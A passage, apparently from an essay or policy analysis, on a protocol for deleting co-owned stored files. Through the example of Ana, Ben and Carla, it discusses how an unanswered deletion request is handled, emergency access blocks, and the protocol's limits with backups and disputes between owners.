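If someone doesn't answer by the deadline, *Right to History* (2026) treats this as a refusal, while *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose whether to end the request or keep it on hold. Neither treats silence as approval. If Ben hasn't answered by 25 January, the request ends and his files stay, though Ana can still delete her own. But if he has already said yes and then ignores the 48-hour notice, his approval stands, because he made a decision and had a chance to reverse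 it. Silence can also mean that the company has an old address, which test requests can reveal. AWS recommends sending its test requests every 90 days, but once a year is probably enough for co-owners.

**Emergencies.** If the workspace starts leaking Carla's records, the company can block all access at once without asking anyone. It then tells both owners what it did and why. It can't use the emergency to purge the files, because blocking access stops the leak and still lets everyone decide later what to do with them. Some emergencies in other systems may need a permanent step. A named person should then authorize it and record the reason, and the affected parties can approve or dispute it afterwards. Mandato adds a later approval to the log without changing the original entry, so the record still shows that nobody had agreed at the time.

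The protocol leaves Carla in a weak position. It checks whether she has asked Ana and Ben to keep her records, but she may not know that anyone is about to delete them. If she wants them erased and Ben wants them kept, someone else still has to decide.

It also can't end a disagreement between the owners. If Ben refuses every request, his files stay until he and Ana reach an agreement.

Both owners still have to trust the storage company, which now records their withdrawals of approval too. If the company keeps backups with another firm, the purge also has to reach a system the company doesn't control. A reservation could cover that step, but while it lasted, Ben could withdraw his approval and still lose the backups.
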